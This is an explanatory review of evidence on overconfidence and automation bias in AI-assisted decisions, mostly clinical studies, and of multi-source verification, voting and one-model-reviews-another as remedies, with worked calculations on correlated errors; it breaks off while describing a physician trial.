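# Multi-source verification and adversarial review as remedies for overconfident AI-assisted decisions: what the evidence supports

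## Overconfidence in AI-assisted decisions and how it is measured

In an AI-assisted decision, an artificial intelligence (AI) system supplies a diagnosis, a risk score or a warning, and a person makes the final choice. People are overconfident when they are more certain of their judgments than their accuracy warrants. In these decisions, they can be overconfident both about the case and about how far to trust the AI system. Human-factors researchers first described the problem in aviation, as Sánchez recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Much of the recent experimental work comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a panel of experts can often establish afterwards which judgment was right.

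One child's record illustrates how AI-assisted decisions can become overconfident. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave clinicians the real, de-identified notes of a child they called River. Half of the clinicians also saw the output of ADIS, a program that marks sentences matching the diagnostic criteria for autism, counts the matches and proposes a decision. ADIS proposed no autism for River, but the expert diagnosis was autism. The screen showed the proposed decision and the number of criteria met but no probabilities, although the underlying model had calculated one for every sentence it marked. Clinicians could therefore tell a close call from a clear one only if they thought to move a strictness slider.

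Two of the six clinicians who saw that verdict made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read only the notes. The researchers had forgotten to delete a sentence stating that River had autism, so four clinicians followed the program's wrong verdict or otherwise decided wrongly even though they had the right answer in writing. Twelve decisions are too few to show that the software caused the difference.

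An AI system is overconfident when the confidence it displays exceeds its accuracy over many cases. Whether or not the system is overconfident, a clinician using it can be, if her confidence in her own final decisions exceeds their accuracy over many cases. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and radiography students X-rays of arms and hands, along with an AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study (57%), so it was overconfident on that set if its average displayed confidence was much above 57%. Participants reported less trust in the AI at the end than at the start.

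In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms with AI assistance. When residents changed their stated confidence but not their rating of the image, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that turn out to be right. A doctor who gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred diagnoses is well calibrated if about eighty are correct, and overconfident if only sixty are. Measuring this takes many cases. A single wrong diagnosis doesn't show overconfidence, because a well-calibrated doctor would still get about one in five wrong at that confidence level.

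The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, turns the comparison into a number. Write *p* for the stated probability that a diagnosis is right, and *o* for the outcome, 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the cases, and lower is better. Suppose a doctor gets six diagnoses right out of ten and states the same confidence each time:

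Stating 90%: (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33

Stating 60%: (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24

The diagnoses are the same in both lines, so the difference in score comes entirely from the confidence she stated. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the score of the doctor who said 90%.

The score also rewards telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. The doctor who gives every diagnosis 60% is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates are of little use to a patient who wants to know whether his diagnosis is one of the six right ones. If she had put 90% on the six right diagnoses and 10% on the four wrong ones, she would have scored 0.01.

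### Error rates and reliance

Many tools flag people without giving a probability. A tool's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Sánchez reports both for the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. Across 38,455 hospitalizations, its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%, so it missed two of every three cases of sepsis and raised the alarm for 17 of every 100 patients without it. Neither figure gives the share of alarms that were correct, which also depends on the base rate, or how common sepsis is among those patients. Clinicians had used the alarm without recognizing how poorly it performed, because they see its alerts one patient at a time.

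Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, including when the machine flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The group of readers was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

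Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice. Measuring either one properly requires knowing what the person answered before seeing the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded these initial answers. Its 46 physicians, all in dermatology, answered 736 questions alone, then saw the answer of an assistant built on a large language model (a program that writes fluent replies in ordinary language) and could change their own. In 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and the assistant was right. Physicians switched to the correct answer in 110 of these (64%) and failed to in 61, which is under-reliance. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (65%) and gave it up in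 17, which is over-reliance.

Some researchers use a looser rule. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents in breast imaging, counts any response that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This rule includes residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI, so it will tend to overcount.

### What wrong advice does to physicians

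*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of wrong AI advice, run in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on large language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

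Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained errors in some cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. The second group's averages include three cases in which the advice had no errors. If the group did as well on those cases as the first group did, its average score on the cases with erroneous advice was about 23 points lower than the first group's, double the raw gap of 11.6 points.

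Accuracy in this trial is a composite score, not the share of correct diagnoses. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each, sensible next steps and their final diagnosis. The trial's two registrations weight the final diagnosis differently. *Trust or Verify?*, the plan Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered in April, gives the best final diagnosis 2 points. The ClinicalTrials.gov record, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces in its August version, gives it 18 points, against 1 for each plausible diagnosis or correct finding. Under the heavier weighting, a physician who accepted one planted diagnosis could lose a large part of the score for that case, so the 14 points mostly reflect acceptance of planted diagnoses and, to a lesser extent, the reasoning behind it.

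The trial's result may show the effect of wrong information from any source, not specifically from a machine. The design cannot rule this out, because both groups had ChatGPT and no group received the same errors from a person. Physicians who would believe a mistaken senior colleague just as readily would have produced the same gap.

Adding a group that read the same flawed recommendations attributed to a human consultant could settle the matter. If scores fell equally in both groups, the objection would be right, but if they fell further when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, that would show physicians trusted it more than a human consultant. A group with no advice would also be worth adding, because without one the trial cannot show how much worse the misled physicians did than they would have done alone.

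*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how physicians reading chest X-rays responded to advice labeled as coming from an AI system or from an experienced radiologist. Human experts had prepared all the advice. The 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but followed it just as much. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong.

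This is good evidence for the objection, with two reservations. First, the experiment varied the name on the advice, but a chatbot may also persuade in ways that a label on human advice cannot reproduce, such as through fluent prose. Second, the label can sometimes affect accuracy. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with the same materials but only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. The dispute matters in practice because, if doctors follow wrong advice from anyone, warning them about AI will do little and someone has to check the advice itself.

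An earlier experiment measured how far experience protects against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist at University Hospital Cologne, and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers simulated a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

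| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

According to Inside Precision Medicine, the very experienced readers had more than 15 years of experience on average and still got fewer than half of these images right. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that this surprised him. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reported that inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow a wrong suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was. Such an error would mean needless follow-up for the woman.

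The falls in the table should be discounted somewhat because the radiologists never read the images unaided, so each fall combines the gain from a right suggestion with the loss from a wrong one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small later experiment on brain scans, had nine readers go through 20 cases with and without AI. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience gave complete protection here but only partial protection in mammography, though the aneurysm result is weaker evidence because there were so few readers at each level.

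Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be with a good system, appearing in 30% of the test images for Dratsch and half of the cases for Qazi's misled group. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists worked with an AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, about 2%. Accuracy dropped after the AI's help in 32 observations, and 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous AI answer. The experiments with planted errors measure how people respond when the AI is wrong, but do not estimate how often it is wrong in clinical practice.

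### Confidence that does not follow accuracy

A physician who follows bad advice but feels uneasy about it may still order another test. Gaube and colleagues found that physicians often relied on inaccurate advice but felt less confident when they did. Leroy and colleagues found no such unease among 21 clinicians, ten of them still in training, who judged River and seven other children. Each clinician decided on four children, two with ADIS and two without, and the researchers coded the clinicians' confidence from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident).

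Average confidence was 1.33 with ADIS and 1.09 without it. Accuracy was lower with ADIS (57.1% against 66.7%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. With ADIS, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. Their confidence was similar in both cases and, if anything, slightly higher when ADIS was wrong (1.40 against 1.31). The results are most worrying for trainees, whose confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15 with ADIS while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. When ADIS was wrong, trainees got none of their four decisions right, while clinicians who had finished their training got four of six right.

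The statistical evidence for these results is weak. The rise in confidence has a p-value of .058, which means that a difference at least that large would occur about 6 times in 100 if the program had no effect on confidence. The usual cut-off is 5 in 100. Leroy and colleagues call the rise a strong trend in their results and a significant difference in their discussion; "strong trend" is the fairer label. The p-value is also only approximate, because they analysed the 84 decisions as if 84 different people had made them. The gap between 62.5% and 40.0% is not significant either, and it is based on ten decisions with a wrong suggestion. The difference between trainees and trained clinicians is significant (p = .031), but it is based on the same ten decisions. The confidence scale doesn't define how often a clinician who ticks "confident" should be right, so a Brier score can't be calculated.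 The study can therefore show confidence and accuracy diverging, but not how overconfident the clinicians were.

### Two remedies and three yardsticks

People usually propose one of two remedies for overconfidence in AI-assisted decisions. Multi-source verification means checking the AI's answer against sources that do not depend on it, such as the clinician's own reading made beforehand, a guideline, a second sensor, or other AI models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used other models in a randomized trial of 72 physicians. Those who saw a confidence signal derived from three models, along with ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw ChatGPT's recommendations alone. Adversarial review means assigning a person, a team or another AI to find what is wrong with the answer.

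How well either remedy appears to work depends on the measure used. Errors caught is the number of wrong answers that the remedy corrects. Overall accuracy also subtracts the right answers that it turns wrong. Harm prevented is the number of people who fare better because of the remedy, and it can be zero even when the other two measures improve. In Chanda and colleagues' study, their assistant helped physicians correct 110 wrong answers, but 23 right answers became wrong after they used it. This net gain of 87 in 736 decisions raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The questions came from existing question banks and no patient's care depended on the answers, so there is no figure for harm prevented.

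## Why a second source helps only when its errors differ

A second source can correct an AI's mistake only if it is right on a case the AI got wrong. How often that happens depends on how accurate the source is and whether the two tend to err on the same cases. An independent check is a second judgment made by a person or system that has not seen the first and is likely to err on different cases.

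### The joint miss rate

Suppose two people read the same X-rays and each misses 10% of the fractures. If their errors are independent, the fractures the first reader missed are no harder for the second than any others, so the second misses 10% of those too. Together they miss 1% of all the fractures.

Correlated errors are mistakes that two sources make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Write *e* for each reader's miss rate. The joint miss rate is *e*² if the errors are independent and *e* if both readers miss exactly the same fractures. The correlation *r* is 0 at the first of these points and 1 at the second, and the joint miss rate rises in a straight line between them:

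joint miss rate = *e*² + *r* · *e*(1 − *e*)

If each reader misses 10% of fractures (*e* = 0.1) and their errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.5, the share of fractures both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second reader catches only 45% of the fractures the first one missed, whereas an independent reader would catch 90%.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second checker most when both checkers are already very reliable. Two checkers that each miss one case in 1,000 will both miss one in a million if their errors are independent, but about 101 in a million if their errors have a correlation (*r*) of only 0.1.

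Even an independent second reader can lower overall accuracy while catching fractures the first one missed. Take 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a fracture, and suppose that each reader misses 10% of the fractures and reports a fracture in 10% of the healthy X-rays. If doctors act whenever either reader reports a fracture, the second reader adds four or five real fractures and about 85 false alarms.

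### A vote between one AI and two people

A vote can correct false alarms as well as misses. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study a vote in which a person and an AI first judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but the second person has to judge a case only when their vote could change the outcome.

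Write pAI for the AI's accuracy and pH for the accuracy of each person, and assume that all three err independently. The vote can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: pH · pAI
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: pH² · (1 − pAI)
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: (1 − pH) · pAI · pH

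When two people and an AI vote and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy is the sum of three probabilities: that the first person and the AI are both right, that only the AI is wrong, and that only the first person is wrong. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the sum is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, which is better than the AI or either person alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the sum is 0.665 + 0.0245 + 0.1995 = 0.889, about six points worse than the AI alone.

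A majority vote among an AI and two people overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so it helps only if two people who agree are more reliable than the AI. Two people who are each independently right 70% of the time are both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%. When they agree, they are right 49 times out of 58, or 84% of the time, so the vote reduces accuracy if the AI alone is right more often than that. For people who are right 90% of the time, the threshold is almost 99%.

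Real errors are less independent than the formula assumes. In Berger and colleagues' data, the tiebreaker was right in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but only 47% of those where the AI was wrong. If the errors had been independent, the two figures would have been about equal.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a more general result about voting in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, larger groups are more likely to be right, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of eleven 92%.

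If independent voters are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes their majority vote less accurate. When three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35% of the time.

The independence assumption can fail even if no voter knows what the others think. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on easy cases, which make up three-quarters of the total, and 40% of the time on hard ones. Each person is right 70% of the time on average, as before. But a very large group gets nearly every easy case right and nearly every hard case wrong, so its accuracy approaches 75% instead of 100%.

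### How checks lose their independence

A checker who sees the first answer before judging is the clearest example of a second source that can share the first one's errors. The radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment saw the suggested category as they read the scans, so their agreement with it was poor evidence that it was right.

Checkers can also share data. ADIS, the autism program, worked from the same notes as the clinicians, so both missed any symptom that nobody had written down. Shared training has a similar effect. Two doctors who learned from the same textbook may have learned the same mistake, and so may two language models trained on much of the same text. Berger and colleagues worry that people who rely on the same language models will come to know the same things. Two coworkers who asked the same chatbot may then look like separate sources when they are not.

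Errors in shared instructions are harder to notice, because both checkers may follow the instructions perfectly. If a guideline sets the wrong threshold for a blood test, two careful doctors will reach the same wrong conclusion, and comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

Agreement between checkers who share errors also makes people overconfident. On yes-or-no questions, two independent people who are each right 70% of the time are right 84% of the time when they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 75%. Someone who assumes their errors are independent will therefore be nine percentage points too confident.

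### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers have tried to make errors independent by having separate people write the same program. In N-version programming, these versions run side by side and the system uses the majority's output. The cost of writing each version long limited the method, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because language models make programs cheap. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently.

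Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

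Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of about 100 standard deviations. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Contact between classmates can't explain the shared failures either. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them, although the Irvine program failed on fewer than one test in 1,000 overall.

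Knight and Leveson found that students who had never met made the same mistakes in their programs. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student allowed for only one of the two angles at which they do. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

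Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, puts the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the vote's failure rate would have been about one in a million, roughly 40 times lower still.

The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the Virginia and Irvine programmers had worked too casually on too small a problem, and that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

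Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and a vote fails when that happens. They found no test of independence in the published UCLA results. They also argue that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that it limited how different the programs could be. Their own specification left out all information about algorithms.

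Knight and Leveson are a party to this dispute and chose which of their critics' words to quote. The strongest evidence on their side comes from a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly. By Knight and Leveson's account, the team tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also found that failures were not independent. The abstract of the team's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also ties the value of redundancy to how independently design faults cause failures. The critics may still be right that stricter methods would reduce shared faults, but Knight and Leveson knew of no experiment that had shown it. They limit their finding to one small program and do not conclude that N-version programming never works.

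American regulators require critical systems in airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and a single machine would need more than 100,000 years to run that long. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at such levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that errors are independent.

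### The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification

The European Union's AI Act requires a second check for remote biometric identification, which includes comparing a face caught on camera with a database to identify the person. Under Article 14(5), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organization may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

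The rule is not yet in force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed several of its main obligations. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the date for this group of high-risk systems. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

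Article 14 does not specify whether "separately" means that neither person sees the other's verdict. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory text, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, tells organizations to have a procedure that ensures separate verification. Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers of high-risk systems stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require providers to hide the system's match score.

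Two people who see the same match score do not judge the match independently, because a high score can make both slightly readier to see a resemblance, even if neither makes an obvious mistake. Suppose that each would confirm 10% of false matches. Both would confirm 1% of false matches if their judgments were independent, but 5.5% if the correlation between their judgments were 0.5.

Requiring two confirmations increases missed identifications, even when the checkers are independent. If each wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, the pair rejects 19%. This is a reasonable tradeoff for fewer false identifications where a false one could lead to an innocent person's arrest.

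Hiding the score and the first verdict would make the two judgments more independent, but only up to a point. The system searches a database for the most similar face, so its false matches tend to be people who look like the person on camera, which makes them hard for anyone to rule out by comparing the two pictures. Evidence of another kind, such as an identity document or proof of where the matched person was at the time, is more likely to expose a lookalike than a second person looking at the same two faces.

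## Checking one AI model with another

A second AI model answers within seconds, without the wait for a second physician to find time to read the case. But two models, like two separately written programs, may make mistakes on the same cases. People combine models in three ways.

In a majority vote, someone asks several models the same question separately and takes the most common answer. This works only when answers can be counted, such as when each model picks a diagnosis from a fixed list. If two models describe the same disease in different words, a person or another program has to decide whether the answers match.

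Agreement between models can also serve as a confidence signal. A person sees one model's answer and how strongly other models support it, then makes the decision, checking more carefully if support is weak. To measure support, a program can have the other models answer the question themselves and count the matches, or the other models can read the first model's answer and rate how likely it is to be right.

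In a review, one model reads another's output and lists the mistakes it finds. A person or the first model then decides which objections are right and corrects the output. The reviewer sees the first model's work, so a review is not an independent check. Each mistaken objection also takes time to rule out.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards, which rank models on fixed sets of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, which covers 71 models, each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On average, pairs agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face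 leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

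More accurate models had more similar errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing removes a program's unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones, and training may do something similar to language models.

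The random-choice baseline makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is. Question writers try to make wrong options tempting, and people would also pick the most tempting one more than a third of the time. If a question's official answer is wrong, models that all answer correctly would be counted as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct.

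Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a stricter baseline. For each question, they estimate how tempting the wrong answers are from the choices of other models, then measure how much more often two models err together than expected. On a scale from 0 (no more than expected) to 1 (the most possible), pairs still averaged about 0.14 across 38 models and ten sets of test questions.

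They also looked for a way to pick models that share fewer errors. They ran the models' answers to open-ended questions through a file-compression program, which detects repeated patterns in text. Pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 on shared errors, and pairs with the least similar patterns scored 0.086. Differences in the answers' meaning had almost no association with shared errors. The association with text patterns is modest and comes from comparing existing models, so it doesn't show that choosing models this way would improve a vote or a review. A hospital could measure shared errors directly by running candidate models on its own past cases.

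Shared errors make agreement between models a weaker sign that an answer is correct. Models can miss the same questions, and they can also choose the same wrong answers. If two models each answer 75% of four-option questions correctly, err independently, and choose among wrong options at random, both are right on 56.3% of the questions and both give the same wrong answer on 2.1%. When they agree, they are right 96% of the time.

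If two models are each right on 75% of the questions, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on Helm, then both are right on 65.6% of the questions and share a wrong answer on 9.4%. An answer they agree on is therefore right 87.5% of the time, so agreement is still worth having in this example. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, since Kim and colleagues' 60% covers the choice of wrong answer and not how often both models are wrong.

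### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 0.843, lower than the 0.905 scored by the most accurate single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

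Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The vote did worse than the best four models but better than the other eleven, and it beat the average model's score of 0.746 by almost ten points. A lawyer who didn't know which model to trust would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random, though a lawyer who had seen the benchmark would have done better to use Gemini, the best model, alone.

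Correlated errors explain much of the shortfall. If fifteen models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. Equal voting also hurt accuracy, since Cohere's Command R, which was right on 58% of the questions, counted as much as Gemini. Dropping the weak models would raise the voters' average accuracy, but the strong ones may share more errors, so the effect on the vote is hard to predict. Kim and colleagues studied a similar tradeoff in a simulated job market and found that firms hired better people when they screened applicants with each company's latest model than when each firm picked a model at random, even though the latest models made more similar errors.

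At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right on 98.7%. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the models collectively know the answer and voting fails to recover it. A right answer among the fifteen is also of no use without a way to identify it.

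The questions that nearly every model missed show where some of the shared errors came from. Two were about a government resolution that the models had not received, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data. Adding more models would not have supplied either one. Models also tended to choose a specific option when the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". One question was itself flawed, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

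### One model reviewing another

A model reviewing another model's answer will approve a mistake that it also makes. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same errors. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. This is a simplified form of review, since a real reviewer can also check the reasoning.

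Song (2026) ran an experiment with real reviews in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, consisting of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each, including a false fact and a contradiction, for a total of 150. Claude and three outside models reviewed the work in 900 sessions under ten arrangements. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the list of planted errors.

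Both sides of the main comparison used two reviews. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh conversation, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The 14-point difference (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0) is unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, though. Its single review in this comparison found 64 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews combined. Song therefore compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, leaving out one piece of work because a session had failed on it. The mixed pair found 82 of the remaining 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. This gap of 4.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). The experiment is therefore as consistent with the advice to use a stronger reviewer as with using a different one.

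The two models' misses overlapped as well. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude found (63%), but only 29 of the 94 that Claude missed (31%), which are the errors a second reviewer is there to catch. Berger and colleagues' human tiebreakers were also right less often on the cases the AI got wrong. Adding Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

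Reviews also produced many findings that matched no planted error, including about seven in ten of GPT-5.4's. Song's scoring counts these as false alarms, though some may be real defects that Claude introduced by accident. Others came from gaps in the reviewer's training. In a rough classification by keyword, these made up 9% of the outside models' false alarms, and most of them were objections that a tool or feature Claude had mentioned did not exist. A model reviewing medical advice could object in the same way to a drug approved after its training ended.

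Song's paper is a single-author preprint that has not been through peer review, although one outside reader posted a public review of the first version. Its records have problems, which Song discloses in detail:

- He excluded one run of 30 reviews by Claude because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. He could not confirm that they were genuine model output.
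- He has no raw output for the other reviews by Claude and calls them unverified.
- GPT-5.4 ran through a tool that could read files on the computer, and Song has no record of which folder it was working in. None of its findings mentions the list of planted errors, but that does not rule out access.
- Nobody checked the matching program by hand. It compared findings with Korean keywords, and in the run behind the main comparison, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English.

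The language mismatch could have understated Claude's performance and so inflated the advantage of adding GPT-5.4. The main comparison also used the most favorable runs available. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

Song also ran the comparison on published results from an older test, in which two models looked for mistakes in their own answers and a third, Claude 3 Opus, checked the same answers. One self-review plus one review by Claude 3 Opus caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two self-reviews (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). That test used weaker models and a different task, so it neither confirms nor refutes the main result. A team choosing a reviewer should give more weight to how many errors the model finds in work like theirs than to whether it comes from a different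 company.

### A traffic light for physicians

None of these experiments involved a person deciding with the AI's help. The closest test is the randomized trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026. It follows their earlier trial in Pakistan, in which wrong advice lowered physicians' scores.

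The 72 physicians, all trained in using language models, each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted a serious error into the recommendation in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, along with an accuracy rating and a colored light for each case.

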